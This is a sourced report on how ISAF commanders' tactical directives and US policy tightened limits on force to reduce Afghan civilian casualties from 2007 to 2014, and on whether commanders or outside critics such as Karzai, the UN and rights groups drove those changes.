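# How rules limiting civilian harm were tightened in Afghanistan and in US policy, and who would revise them if machines chose targets

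## What rules limit the use of force beyond the law of war?

The law of war sets the outer limit on what soldiers may do to an enemy and to nearby civilians. Most armed forces add narrower limits, so a soldier can break an order about force without breaking the law. Between 2007 and 2014, the generals who commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan repeatedly added such limits, hoping their troops would kill fewer Afghan civilians. The United States tried to make the practice permanent policy with an action plan in 2022, and abandoned most of it in 2025. Armed forces have meanwhile begun to hand parts of target selection to software, so it matters how the earlier limits came about and who revised them. In this report, a restraint rule is any rule, directive or threshold that forbids or discourages force the law would allow.

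### The law of war

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) restates three relevant duties in *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*, a teaching case on Afghanistan. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids them to attack if they expect incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The duty of precautions requires them to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible, including in their choice of weapon and method, to avoid or at least minimise harm to them.

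These duties leave commanders considerable discretion, and an attack that kills civilians can be lawful. No number defines "excessive" civilian harm. The commander judges it before the attack from the information available, and two honest commanders may judge differently. The test also applies to each attack separately and does not count total deaths across attacks. A hundred strikes may each pass it even if the combined deaths turn a province against the force that carried them out.

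### Rules of engagement, directives and estimates

Rules of engagement are orders stating when force is permitted. They can be stricter than the law of war but cannot permit anything it forbids. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves a standing set, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in its current form in 2005. Commanders at every level write further rules for their own missions, within the law and their superiors' rules. Troops rarely see the full text and carry a summary on a pocket card.

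A tactical directive is a commander's written guidance on how to use the force that the rules of engagement permit. Commanders in Afghanistan began to issue such directives in 2007. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010), which a small team of analysts and officers carried out with the backing of Generals David Petraeus and Stanley McChrystal, gives the fullest account of how these layers of limits fitted together. According to the study, the rules of engagement determine when force is legally justified, while a directive conveys the commander's intent and is not legally binding. The study quotes an American investigating officer on the difference: "Just because we can shoot does not mean that we should shoot."

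In practice, guidance and orders sometimes overlapped. Most paragraphs of McChrystal's July 2009 directive appealed to judgement, but it also "only authorized" bombs and shells against homes under limited conditions, which is the language of an order. McChrystal told the study team that troops sometimes took directives as tactics to follow, when he had meant them as principles to guide their thinking.

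Planned strikes also go through a collateral damage estimate. Staff use the weapon's effects, the construction of nearby buildings and the number of people likely to be in them at that hour to estimate how many civilians a strike would probably harm. A commander can set a threshold above which a strike needs approval from someone more senior. The threshold is also a restraint rule, since a strike that exceeds it may still be proportionate in law.

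### Self-defence and hostile intent

American rules of engagement always preserve self-defence, which the standing rules describe as a commander's right and obligation. Troops may fire in response to a hostile act, meaning an attack on them, or to demonstrated hostile intent. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against American troops or others they protect, and the American definition also includes threats of force meant to impede their mission. The US Navy training text *Marine Corps Embassy Security Guards and other special security* explains that once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, troops may attack its members without waiting for a hostile act or hostile intent, though this helps little against fighters who dress as farmers.

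Much therefore depended on how soldiers interpreted behaviour. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* divides this judgement into whether the conduct is really hostile and whether the threat is immediate. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb, or he may be working his field while the air is cool. In Kandahar City, a car came out of a side street straight at a military convoy. One soldier saw that the driver was arguing with his wife, called to the others to brace for impact, and let the car hit them. A soldier who hadn't noticed the argument could have shot the driver without breaking his rules.

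Troops in Afghanistan also did not all use the same definition of self-defence. Non-American soldiers who saw hostile intent but were in no immediate danger had to follow the coalition's rules for attacks, which required them to rule out collateral damage first. American troops could treat the same situation as self-defence under their own standing rules and skip that step. An American patrol and a Dutch patrol watching the same man dig might therefore have had different permissions to use force.

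Escalation of force is the series of steps, from warning to lethal fire, that troops use on people who approach a checkpoint, convoy or patrol. The steps serve two different purposes. One is to answer a threat that is already clear, such as a crowd throwing stones, with no more force than necessary. The other is to find out whether there is a threat, as when a car keeps rolling towards a checkpoint. The study team looked at 43 incidents reported between January and May 2010 and found clear hostile intent at the outset in only four. In the rest, soldiers were using the steps as a test, which a driver could fail by not understanding the signals. One unit might signal with white lights and the next with green. Canadian troops acquired green lasers to stop traffic, but asked some Afghans for their opinion only just before issuing them. The Afghans were puzzled that a green light, which means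 go, was being used to tell drivers to stop.

### Planned strikes and air support

Before a planned strike, staff have time to watch the target, estimate the likely damage, and pick a weapon or an hour that spares people nearby. In close air support, troops in a fight call for an aircraft to attack an enemy near them, and the decision may take only minutes. The study team found that most civilian casualties came from unplanned force, at checkpoints or in air support. Some ground commanders prepared for air support by having their staff measure buildings across their areas, so that a pilot could strike quickly and still take account of the likely damage.

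Under American doctrine, the ground commander bears ultimate responsibility for air support. He is often under fire and may see less than the pilot or an analyst in the United States watching the aircraft's video. Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024) drew on more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm in *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations*. Among the recurring causes they name is that someone knew a detail that would have stopped the attack, but it did not reach the people who needed it.

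### A house that may hold a family

An invented case shows how different layers of rules can lead to different decisions. Two gunmen open fire on a patrol from the upper window of a walled farmhouse. The patrol takes cover behind an earth bank, and nobody is hurt. An aircraft overhead can bomb the house. Nobody has seen a civilian, though one soldier noticed washing on a line that morning.

The patrol may attack the gunmen because they are fighting, and the gunmen have made the house a military objective by firing from it. Any family inside keeps its protection as civilians. The patrol's commander asks the pilot to look again, chooses the smallest bomb that would end the shooting, and concludes that the expected civilian harm would not be excessive compared with the advantage of stopping an attack on his men. Another officer might disagree, but if the commander's judgement is reasonable,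 the strike is lawful. The rules of engagement also permit it, since the patrol is responding to a hostile act.

Under a directive like McChrystal's, the commander must also ask whether he needs the bomb. His men have cover, so they could use a sniper, move around to the other side, wait, or leave. If a family is inside, bombing the two gunmen may lead the village to stop warning patrols about buried bombs. The directive discourages the strike, though the gunmen may well escape and shoot at someone else later.

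The answer changes if two soldiers lie wounded in the open and nothing else will stop the fire. The self-defence clause in the July 2009 directive then leaves the commander free to call in the bomb. Most of the argument about these directives concerned situations between these two cases, where the commander could not be sure which one he was in.

The extra caution around houses was justified. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* found that, among American air attacks that harmed civilians between 2007 and mid-2009, those on or beside a compound killed an average of ten civilians, while the others killed an average of one.

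### The force in Afghanistan

The International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) began in 2001 as a small force with a United Nations mandate to secure Kabul. According to NATO's *ISAF's mission in Afghanistan (2001-2014)*, the alliance took over its leadership in August 2003 and extended it across the country by October 2006, and the force peaked at more than 130,000 troops from 51 nations. Operation Enduring Freedom, a separate American-led campaign with its own chain of command, ran alongside it. The two moved closer in October 2008, when the ISAF commander, General David McKiernan, also took charge of a new headquarters, US Forces-Afghanistan. His successors held both posts, answering to NATO for one and to US Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East and Afghanistan, for the other. Even under one commander, the two missions kept their separate definitions of self-defence,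 and member nations could add restrictions for their own troops.

Seven American generals in turn led ISAF from February 2007, except for a few days in 2010 when a British deputy, Lieutenant General Nick Parker, stood in.

| ISAF commander | In post |
|---|---|
| Dan McNeill | February 2007 to June 2008 |
| David McKiernan | June 2008 to June 2009 |
| Stanley McChrystal | June 2009 to June 2010 |
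| David Petraeus | July 2010 to July 2011 |
| John Allen | July 2011 to February 2013 |
| Joseph Dunford | February 2013 to August 2014 |
| John Campbell | August to December 2014 |

Defense Secretary Robert Gates asked McKiernan to resign early from both commands in May 2009. UPI's *General: More troops needed in Afghanistan* reports that Gates wanted new leadership for the Obama administration's new strategy, which was counterinsurgency.

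### Why counterinsurgents protect civilians

The US Army and Marine Corps had set out their doctrine for counterinsurgency in the field manual *FM 3-24/MCWP 3-33.5* in December 2006. It starts from the premise that most people in an insurgency are committed to neither side. Insurgents draw recruits, shelter and information from these people and can replace their dead quickly, so killing every insurgent is normally impossible. It is easier to cut the movement off from its support. That requires the population to accept its government as legitimate, which it is unlikely to do while it is unsafe. The manual therefore calls security for civilians the "cornerstone" of the effort.

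An operation that kills five insurgents is counterproductive if its collateral damage leads fifty more people to join them. The manual offers this as an illustration, without data. It tells soldiers that they may have to accept more risk as violence falls, and that commanders may then tighten the rules of engagement. The manual also says that extremist fighters often have to be killed, and that the advice to use less force does not apply when the enemy is "coming over the barricades".

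McChrystal adopted almost all of this reasoning. His directive acknowledges that civilian deaths are a legal and moral issue, but also calls them "an overarching operational issue" because loss of popular support would decide the war. This argument can persuade a sceptical infantryman when an appeal to conscience might not. But it makes the case for protecting civilians depend on the kind of war being fought. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study*, written by people who wanted civilian casualties taken seriously everywhere, concedes that commanders fighting an equally strong state would probably give them less weight.

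Lewis and colleagues dispute that conclusion and the idea that protecting civilians means holding back. They argue that forces that know where civilians are and study their own mistakes can reduce harm and also hit the right target more often. They have a point, since better information about where civilians live doesn't rule out any strikes. But a rule against bombing the farmhouse does, and somebody has to decide that the protection justifies giving up the strike.

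The field manual expects armies to reach such decisions by learning. Units should observe, draw lessons and apply them, and senior commanders may need to seek new policies when the old ones no longer fit. Civilian deaths are hard to handle this way, because a lawful strike gives a disciplinary investigator nothing to pursue, and in 2010 the study team could find no person or office in the Department of Defense responsible for assessing the problem as a whole. Lewis, who had been an analyst on that team, and his colleagues write that the American approach to protecting civilians emerged "in the cauldron of military operations", which would credit soldiers in the field. But President Hamid Karzai had been protesting for years before McChrystal arrived, and journalists and campaigners were also applying pressure. Who notices that lawful force is doing damage, and who then changes the rule?

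## What did the Afghan tactical directives order, and how did they take effect?

ISAF gave its troops the changes to the rules in a series of written directives. General Dan McNeill issued the first on 28 June 2007, after coalition fire had killed civilians in several incidents. Lieutenant General David Barno, an earlier American commander in Afghanistan, had already agreed principles on the use of force with President Karzai, which soldiers called the "Karzai 15". McNeill added the argument that, although his troops were winning their battles, strategic success depended on the trust of Afghans, so every civilian they killed or injured made them less effective.

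In the passages of his directive that appear in the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study*, McNeill asked units to review their tactics and make sure they were doing everything "reasonable and prudent" to keep Afghan support. Those passages do not prohibit anything. A month later, in July 2007, NATO announced that it would use smaller bombs, suspend attacks when civilians might be harmed, and let the Afghan army search houses, according to Human Rights Watch's *Airstrikes*.

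### McKiernan's two directives

General David McKiernan issued a revised directive on 2 September 2008, eleven days after a deadly coalition operation in the village of Azizabad. He told commanders to use Afghan soldiers and police for house searches whenever possible, and to be discriminating with air and ground firepower. He also wanted ISAF to publish information faster when someone alleged that it had killed civilians. *Directive Aimed at Minimizing Civilian Casualties* (Garamone, 2008), from the Pentagon's news service, reports that he said about 90 percent of the directive re-emphasised existing procedures. Civilian deaths halved that month but rose again in October. *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict*, the annual report of the United Nations mission (UNAMA), attributes the September fall partly to the new guidance and partly to Ramadan and Pakistani operations across the border.

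McKiernan amended the directive in October and issued a fuller version in December. The study team cites a text of 8 December, while Trend's *NATO troops ordered to do more to avoid civilian casualties* (2009), which carries a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, dates it 30 December. The December version replaced "whenever possible" with a rule that Afghan forces had to lead every search of a home, mosque or cultural site unless there was a clear and identified danger from the building. Operations without Afghan partners "must be the exception". Troops had to make their warning signals unambiguous and repeat them, and McKiernan promised to investigate civilian casualties immediately, together with the Afghan authorities.

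### McChrystal's directive of July 2009

General Stanley McChrystal issued his own directive at the start of July 2009, about two weeks after taking command. ISAF released most of the reasoning but withheld the most specific instructions for security reasons.

The central passage of the text that the ICRC reprints required leaders at all levels to "scrutinize and limit" close air support against residential compounds, the walled family homes of rural Afghanistan, and other places where it was likely to kill civilians. McChrystal restricted attacks on compounds further, authorising bombs and indirect fire (mortar or artillery shells from crews who usually can't see the target) only under "very limited and prescribed conditions". ISAF withheld the conditions, so outsiders cannot tell how narrow they were.

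Officials explained that if fighters took cover in a compound, a patrol could break contact and wait for them to come out instead of calling for aircraft, according to Garamone (2009), in *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*. The Los Angeles Times (2009) had reported the same principle in June, that troops who did not know whether civilians were in a building should move away if they could do so safely. McChrystal did not change the rules of engagement, including the steps that pilots took before bombing, such as flying low over the enemy or firing marking rockets.

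A note in the directive preserved the right to self-defence. Commanders could still protect their troops with bombs or shells if they determined that no other options were available "to effectively counter the threat". ISAF withheld the list of options too. Even when defending his patrol, a commander had to consider the alternatives before he bombed a house.

McChrystal also told commanders to weigh the gain from close air support against civilian casualties, which would make success harder in the long run. This was stricter than the legal test of proportionality, which judges each attack separately. McChrystal counted civilian deaths as a military loss and added them up over the whole campaign, so a strike that was clearly proportionate under the law could still fail his test.

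He asked troops to absorb his intent rather than follow a formula for the comparison, writing, "I cannot prescribe the appropriate use of force for every condition." He acknowledged that restraint would put them at risk, but argued that a hostile population would be far more dangerous.

The rules on entering buildings were more definite. Afghan forces always had to be the ones to enter an Afghan house, with the support of local authorities and with regard for sensitivities about women. McKiernan had made an exception for dangerous buildings, but the released 2009 text has none for houses. ISAF troops could not enter or fire on a mosque or other religious or historical site except in self-defence. The full directive also required them to assess the damage and check for civilian casualties after a strike, which some units found impossible in hostile terrain.

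The rules were newer to some forces than to others. Officers of Britain's Royal Air Force told the trade publication AIN that McChrystal had brought ISAF into line with procedures they had long followed (*ISAF adopts UK air rules*, 2009). US Marines in the south, however, had come to rely on air support before deploying because it was fast and decisive, and bombing a compound had been their preferred option. They told the study team that under the directive it became their last option and they went back to manoeuvre and small arms, since a marine can choose his target more carefully with a rifle than with a bomb.

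### Orders on night raids, driving and warning shots

McChrystal later extended this approach to other ISAF practices that antagonised Afghans. Early in 2010 he issued an order on night raids, which covered any offensive operation that entered a building between dusk and dawn. He kept it classified until 5 March, when ISAF (2010) released extracts. Troops had to consider all other feasible options first. If they went ahead, they had to take Afghan forces with them, involve those forces in planning as early as possible, and notify Afghan government representatives beforehand. The Afghan forces were to be the first that the occupants saw and heard, and women were to search women. Troops had to record whatever they seized or damaged, leave a receipt, and explain how to claim compensation for damage.

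McChrystal restricted night raids because nearly every Afghan he talked to brought them up as the greatest irritant, although few had experienced one. He maintained that the raids reduced the potential for civilian casualties, so a casualty count could not have led him to this rule. An Afghan man who reached for a gun to defend his home against intruders could look like an insurgent, and even a raid that hurt nobody could leave a family feeling dishonoured.

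The Canadian military said its troops already worked this way, according to the Red Deer Advocate's *Top commander bans night raids without Afghan troops present*. ISAF also had to change its existing directives on driving and medical facilities to put the order into effect. A separate order banned warning shots. McChrystal's headquarters meant it for ground troops, but airmen, who use warning shots for other purposes, at first thought it applied to them too.

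### How the commander's intent reached the troops

McChrystal told the study team in February 2010 that "directives only get you so far". A directive set out his specific intent, but he then had to "hammer it constantly". He thought that talking about civilian casualties often and asking many questions persuaded subordinates that he was serious. He raised the subject in his daily update briefings and on visits to units. He also apologised to Afghans in person after major incidents, and said publicly that he wanted the number of civilian casualties to reach zero.

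Officers below him noticed what he asked about and began asking about it too. One battalion commander discussed civilian casualties and the directive at his monthly conference, and his senior sergeant raised them with the sergeants in the platoons. The battalion then posted its lessons on a website for the whole brigade.

Another unit set up working groups on the rules of engagement, which met monthly to review recent engagements, watch the gun-camera tapes and discuss how any rule change would affect the next engagement. The groups also turned the directive into short tactical scenarios to train crews for ambiguous situations. The unit's commander wanted to teach his leaders how to think rather than what to think. Other units used similar scenarios, and soldiers widely believed that they worked, though nobody seems to have measured whether they did.

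The study team found that the directive's effects ranged from no discernible change to major changes in how a unit operated. Timing affected how well units absorbed it. Units that received the directive before they trained for deployment could build it into their exercises. Those already in Afghanistan had to change their habits mid-tour, and they most often described a real change of mindset. Some commanders with counterinsurgency experience saw little in the directive that they didn't already believe.

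Some of the changes went beyond what McChrystal had ordered. Aircrews tended to use smaller weapons and flew more missions meant to frighten fighters away without shooting. One ground commander began consulting local Afghan leaders before air strikes and accepted the delays this caused.

ISAF was less good at rewarding restraint. Its troops were commonly required to report only bad outcomes, so there was no record when a soldier took a risk and spared a family. Many commanders told the study team that they gave no medals or commendations for such decisions because they expected their troops to make them.

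### Did the wording or the emphasis matter?

The study team, which had access to the classified versions, concluded that McChrystal's directive "did not differ significantly from its predecessors". Air strikes nevertheless killed fewer civilians after he issued it, so the team suggested that the biggest cause of change may have been his emphasis on the issue. McKiernan's December text supports the claim that the directives were similar, because it already called for Afghan-led searches and restraint in every engagement. McChrystal's backing had made the study possible, so a finding that credits his leadership warrants some caution, but the team also criticised the gaps in his guidance.

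The pattern of casualties suggests that the wording mattered too. ISAF's guidance was most specific about air support, and civilian casualties from air strikes fell. Casualties in escalation-of-force incidents rose over the same period, although McChrystal's emphasis covered all civilian deaths. The comparison is imperfect because more troops were arriving and more of them met Afghan drivers on the roads. Still, emphasis seems to have worked best when it backed a definite limit that a subordinate could be asked about.

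### Petraeus stops commanders adding restrictions

Constant pressure from the top made officers anxious to comply, and they wrote stricter rules of their own. One army brigade required an officer in an operations centre, ranked major or higher, to approve every use of an air-delivered weapon. In April 2010 an air commander gave his crews five questions to consider before engaging, and some airmen found these more restrictive than the directive. Soldiers could not always tell which limits came from McChrystal and which came from officers below him.

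General David Petraeus faced questions about this at his confirmation hearing in June 2010. In a 2016 article reprinted by the ICRC, he and the former army officer Christopher Kolenda recall that Petraeus reviewed the directives and found them generally sound, but concluded that the added restrictions were making troops miss opportunities and harder to protect. His own directive of 1 August 2010 therefore barred subordinate commanders from restricting the guidance further without his approval.

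The rest of the text loosened little, and parts were stricter than what McChrystal had released. Before using bombs or indirect fire, the commander approving the strike had to determine that no civilians were present. If the commander could not assess the risk, Petraeus prohibited the strike except under two conditions. ISAF withheld these conditions but said they concerned the danger to its own and Afghan forces. The released text applied this test to any target, not only to residential compounds. ISAF (2010) added that a commander had to ask whether people might be inside a building even if it was in poor condition or had already been bombed.

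Petraeus also expected every operation and patrol to include Afghan forces, and told commanders to reinforce the right of self-defence. He wanted troops to be confident using force when they needed it, which McChrystal had covered more briefly in his text.

The ban on additions gave soldiers one standard to learn, but it also stopped local commanders from tightening the rules themselves. A colonel who concluded from experience that his district needed a stricter limit had to persuade headquarters in Kabul to order it.

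### Allen's limit on bombing homes

Petraeus revised the directive again in July 2011, shortly before he left. General John Allen replaced it that November (ISAF, 2011). Allen's directive required troops to presume that every Afghan was a civilian and every compound a civilian structure until it was apparent otherwise. They also had to presume that civilians were present wherever they saw signs of habitation. Allen expected commanders to investigate apparent breaches of the directive even if nobody had been hurt, which could expose bad habits before anyone was killed. In December, ISAF issued a companion order, the *Night Operations Tactical Directive*, which stated that Afghan forces took part in every night operation.

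In June 2012 an air strike on a house in Logar province killed insurgents and 18 civilians, and Allen reached an understanding with Karzai. On 12 June he ordered coalition forces not to use aerial munitions against civilian dwellings. Under Petraeus, a commander could bomb a house once he had determined that it held no civilians. Allen removed that option and allowed air strikes on homes only in self-defence, when no other means would work. His order did not cover artillery, and ISAF (2012) said it would use "other conventional methods" against insurgents in houses.

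Karzai described the same agreement differently, telling reporters that foreign forces could not bomb Afghan homes "even when they are under attack", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Afghan leader says NATO airstrikes on homes ‘absolutely banned’* (2012). An ISAF spokesman repeated that self-defence was an exception. Lieutenant General Curtis Scaparrotti, Allen's deputy for operations, said the rules of engagement had not changed.

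The concession affected few missions. According to figures Scaparrotti gave in Stars and Stripes' *US agrees to limit, not eliminate, airstrikes on Afghan homes*, 32 of more than 1,300 strikes in the previous six months (about one in forty) had targeted residential compounds, and five of those 32 had harmed civilians. ISAF also kept the exception for troops in danger.

### Two definitions of hostile intent

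All these limits had an exception for self-defence, so how much they restricted soldiers in practice depended on whose definition of hostile intent the soldiers followed. An American general told Human Rights Watch in 2007 that NATO's definition required "manifest and overwhelming force". The American definition required only the threat of imminent force, and a senior American general said that "imminent does not have to mean instantaneous".

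The difference mattered most when soldiers saw a threat but were not yet in danger. Non-American troops then had to meet the conditions of ISAF rules 421 and 422 before firing. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* concludes that in such cases the American definition of "imminent" effectively exempted American troops from ISAF's rules for offensive operations.

The American rules still required a real judgement that force was imminent. A top American commander defended their breadth to Human Rights Watch. He wanted the officer on the ground to have flexibility within the law, and thought the ISAF definition had "no teeth" because every country applied its own standards anyway. Coalition members could indeed add their own restrictions, but these could only make ISAF's rules tighter for their troops, while the American definition let American troops avoid conditions that bound the others.

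The American standing rules and ISAF's rules still differed after McChrystal's directive. The study team examined incidents from early 2010 in which American troops judged that they faced hostile intent. On 10 February, a patrol on a road called Route Cowboy saw several men and vehicles with a machine gun and rifles, and suspected them of planting a bomb. Five days later, an American platoon patrolling with Afghan soldiers encountered another group suspected of planting bombs in the village of Tirrenan. The team considered such judgements consistent with the American standing rules, but potentially inconsistent with ISAF's rules and McChrystal's intent. It found that broad readings of hostile intent had contributed to civilian casualties.

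No ISAF commander narrowed the American definition of an imminent threat in the released directives. McChrystal and his successors could tell troops to look for another option before bombing a house, and could keep checking whether they had. But soldiers judged whether a threat was imminent under standing rules that the Secretary of Defense had approved.

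## Did commanders or outside critics drive the restraint?

Generals signed all of these directives, and several have since said that the force learned restraint by fighting. Afghan officials and campaigners had been telling them for years that air strikes were killing families, and the rules changed only when denying this had become too damaging.

### What officers learned in the field

Christopher Kolenda, who later advised McChrystal, commanded American troops in the Afghan mountains in 2007. On 27 July his friend Tom Bostick, who led one of his units, died in a long firefight. *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm* (Kolenda, Reid and colleagues, 2016) reports that Bostick's successor then spent more time with the village elders, who said they had welcomed the Americans in the hope of development but had got dead relatives, searched houses and a corrupt government instead.

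The elders also explained how the local insurgency had started. Rivals had given American troops false tips about community leaders, including a famous veteran of the war against the Soviets who had at first spoken in favor of the Americans. American forces hunted him, he took up arms, and Kolenda's men were now fighting his revolt. He stopped fighting about six months later, after the unit had worked with the elders.

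Kolenda had regarded civilian deaths as sad but inevitable, as long as troops obeyed the law. He came to think that deaths caused lawfully could still do strategic damage, and he made this case to McChrystal before McChrystal took command. McChrystal said, "We're going to lose this fucking war if we don't stop killing civilians." In June 2009 he warned senior officers by video link that air power contained "the seeds of our own destruction" if used irresponsibly, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. to limit air power in Afghanistan* (2009).

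The presumption of civilian status in General John Allen's 2011 directive is the clearest example of a rule that came out of the force's own inquiries. Allen told Kolenda and colleagues that when his headquarters investigated incidents, it often found that soldiers had mistaken the victims' ordinary activities for hostile acts. When some commanders objected that the presumption would restrict them too much, he showed them data that most of the force's bombs and shells fell in open country, and that the mistakes came from the much smaller number used near homes.

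Petraeus's actions in 2010 are also hard to attribute to critics of civilian deaths. Senators were asking whether the rules endangered American troops, so loosening them would have been easier, yet he raised the standard for strikes outside self-defence. He did, however, say that he meant the directive to reassure Karzai as well as his own soldiers and the American public.

Petraeus and McChrystal also invited scrutiny. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* grew out of conversations about the value of an independent study between the two generals and a third person, whose name the Pentagon blacked out. They gave the team unusual access to their forces, but the study lead worked at Harvard University, and the team interviewed Afghan officials and aid organisations as well as soldiers. The team began work in November 2009, four months after McChrystal's directive, so the study cannot have prompted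 it, but it does show what the generals wanted to learn next.

Some units changed their methods without an order from Kabul. One task force set up a joint team with local leaders before operations and let it decide, for instance, whether an air strike needed the governor's approval. When insurgents occupied one compound, the team decided to strike only after its elders had phoned the owners, who said they had left the day before. Another task force brought officials from the Afghan defence, interior and intelligence services into its headquarters and let them stop operations against sensitive targets.

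The study team traced even some of these local changes, those made by American special operations forces, to attention from the media and the Afghan government. One of the two main special operations elements changed its approach, while the other received a new mission with fewer raids and more training of Afghan forces.

### Karzai's protests

President Karzai was complaining about civilian casualties long before American commanders made them a priority. His defence and interior ministers told the study team in April 2010 that he felt that after 2005 the United States had ignored his protests and tried to silence him by bringing up corruption. Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* opens with his statement from April 2008 that he wanted an end to civilian casualties and would not be satisfied with a reduction. He also threatened to restrict American operations.

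Karzai could not command foreign troops, but they were in Afghanistan to support his government, and a public quarrel with him undermined their stated purpose. Petraeus later said that civilian casualties had threatened the coalition's whole relationship with Karzai. Kolenda and colleagues add that Karzai used the issue against the United States, which suggests that he pressed it for political reasons as well as out of grief for the dead.

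Petraeus also conceded that Karzai had often been right about the facts. Commanders at first presumed that the dead were insurgents and disputed his claims, sometimes in public. Petraeus thought that in probably a majority of cases, it emerged after a few days that the force had killed civilians. David Sedney, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, recalled that officials told Karzai their intelligence was excellent and became more insistent when evidence contradicted them. McChrystal told the study team that he too had defended his troops' accounts early in his command and had to apologise when those accounts proved wrong.

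These admissions weaken the claim that the force learned restraint on its own. Officers can't learn from an air strike that killed a family unless they accept that the strike killed them, and until about 2009 many officers treated such reports as enemy propaganda.

### Azizabad and Granai

On the night of 21–22 August 2008, American and Afghan troops went to the village of Azizabad in Herat province to find a Taliban commander. They came under fire and called in air support, and an American gunship destroyed several houses. Kolenda and colleagues write that a local contractor for American forces had reported a rival contractor as Taliban to get rid of him, and that the rival's militia fired on the patrol. US Central Command maintained in its later review that the target had been a Taliban meeting.

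The first American inquiry counted five to seven dead civilians and 30 to 35 dead Taliban. Investigators from the United Nations and Afghanistan's Independent Human Rights Commission put the civilian dead at 78 to 92, most of them women and children. For weeks American officials dismissed the villagers' account. On 8 September a mobile phone video emerged showing about 40 bodies, and McKiernan asked Central Command to send a general to investigate again. Brigadier General Michael Callan concluded on 1 October that 33 civilians and 22 militants had died, and that the strike was lawful and proportionate.

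Callan had a serious objection to the higher figures. The outside investigators relied heavily on villagers' statements, and 82 of the 89 names on the UN list also appeared on a list the villagers had compiled earlier, so the counts were not independent. Campaigners replied that he had dismissed consistent testimony by assuming that the witnesses wanted money or political advantage. The true number remains in dispute. But Callan's own figure was more than four times the highest earlier American count, and the second inquiry probably would not have happened without outside evidence. Karzai's chief of staff at the time called Azizabad a turning point for the president.

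On 4 May 2009, an American B-1 bomber dropped 500- and 2,000-pound bombs on compounds in the village of Granai, in Farah province, during a battle with the Taliban. American investigators found that at least 26 civilians had probably died, along with at least 78 Taliban, and accepted that nobody would ever establish the exact toll. The Afghan human rights commission counted as many as 86 civilian deaths, and the Afghan government counted around 140. Afghans protested across the country, and members of parliament called for a complete ban on air strikes.

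The military inquiry found that the crew and the ground troops had obeyed the rules of engagement, but that three of the strikes had not followed McKiernan's guidance to first make sure that no civilians were present. McChrystal inherited a rule that had been poorly enforced, which helps explain why he kept so much of the old wording and spent so much effort making subordinates take it seriously.

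### The UN, the campaigners and the allies

The UN mission in Afghanistan began to record civilian casualties systematically in 2007, when ISAF kept no central record of the harm it caused, according to Every Casualty's *Casualty recording in Afghanistan*. The two organisations found it hard to discuss incidents usefully because ISAF often had only a denial to offer in response to the UN's file. Once ISAF kept its own records, they could compare investigations. The UN's human rights staff directed most of their private lobbying at the international forces.

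A senior British air force commander complained to AIN in 2009 that the UN mission's figures counted mortars, artillery and rockets as air strikes. If he was right, anyone using those figures to decide how tightly to restrict aircraft would have blamed pilots for deaths that gunners caused.

Human Rights Watch counted 556 civilians killed in 47 air strikes between January 2006 and July 2008, but NATO and Central Command disputed the figure, according to AIN's *Report Scores Civilian Deaths, Shortcomings in U.S./NATO Afghan Air Ops* (2008). Human Rights Watch blamed the combination of small ground forces and overwhelming air power, and military analysts later reached a similar conclusion. Human Rights Watch (2008) also said that changes it had advocated had reduced the rate of civilian casualties since July 2007. NATO announced changes to its bombing that month, but the timing alone does not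 show whose advice it was following.

The Campaign for Innocent Victims in Conflict (CIVIC), an American organisation, concentrated on what happened to families after civilians were harmed. *Losing the People* (Gaston and Wright, 2009) drew on interviews with 143 Afghans harmed by the war. One man had watched 47 relatives and neighbours die in an air strike in July 2008. He said people were angry because nobody from ISAF had come to see what had happened or apologise. Another man had lost a relative to Canadian fire in 2007. Months later an American aid programme helped the family, and he no longer held the death against foreign forces.

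A battle report would have contained neither reaction. The study team later cited *Losing the People* for its finding that Afghans generally wanted compensation together with an apology and an explanation.

Allied governments also had influence, though there is little evidence that they pressed for particular rules. Repeated civilian casualties during the Kosovo war of 1999 threatened to break up the NATO coalition, so an American general commanding dozens of national contingents in Afghanistan had reason to worry about how much civilian harm allies would tolerate. McChrystal may have drawn on existing British practice in 2009, but the resemblance does not show that the British government asked for the change.

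### What the timing shows

The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* concluded that guidance had "chased" individual incidents, often those with many casualties or wide press coverage. Soldiers found the resulting scattered documents hard to manage. Four cases show how quickly new guidance could follow an incident.

| Incident | Civilians killed | Next guidance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azizabad, 22 August 2008 | 33 to 92 | McKiernan's revised directive, 2 September 2008 | 11 days |
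| Granai, 4 May 2009 | At least 26 to about 140 | McChrystal's directive, 1 July 2009 | 58 days |
| Kunduz, 4 September 2009 | About 30 | New definition of "troops in contact", 14 October 2009 | 40 days |
| Logar, June 2012 | 18 | Allen's order on bombing homes, 12 June 2012 | Under two weeks |

At Kunduz, German troops called for an air strike on hijacked fuel tankers while a crowd was taking fuel from them. ISAF then redefined "troops in contact", a term units used when requesting air support, to stop units from using self-defence criteria where they did not apply.

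Azizabad is the best evidence that outside pressure drove the restraint. McKiernan issued his directive on a day when American officials were still saying that at most seven civilians had died, and six days before the video emerged. He cannot have been acting on the second inquiry's findings, because he had not yet asked for a second inquiry. But the political situation had changed. The Afghan cabinet had announced that it would renegotiate the terms on which foreign troops stayed, and had demanded an end to air strikes on civilian targets and to house searches without Afghan forces. McKiernan's directive dealt with both subjects, although NATO had promised something similar on searches a year earlier.

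It is harder to tell what drove the restraint after Granai. McChrystal took command on 15 June 2009, Central Command published its summary of the inquiry on 19 June, and ISAF released the unclassified directive on 6 July, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009). The summary recommended putting the avoidance of civilian casualties first unless troops faced a direct or imminent threat. The public outcry, the official inquiry and the appointment of a new commander with firm views all came within two months, so the dates do not show how much each contributed.

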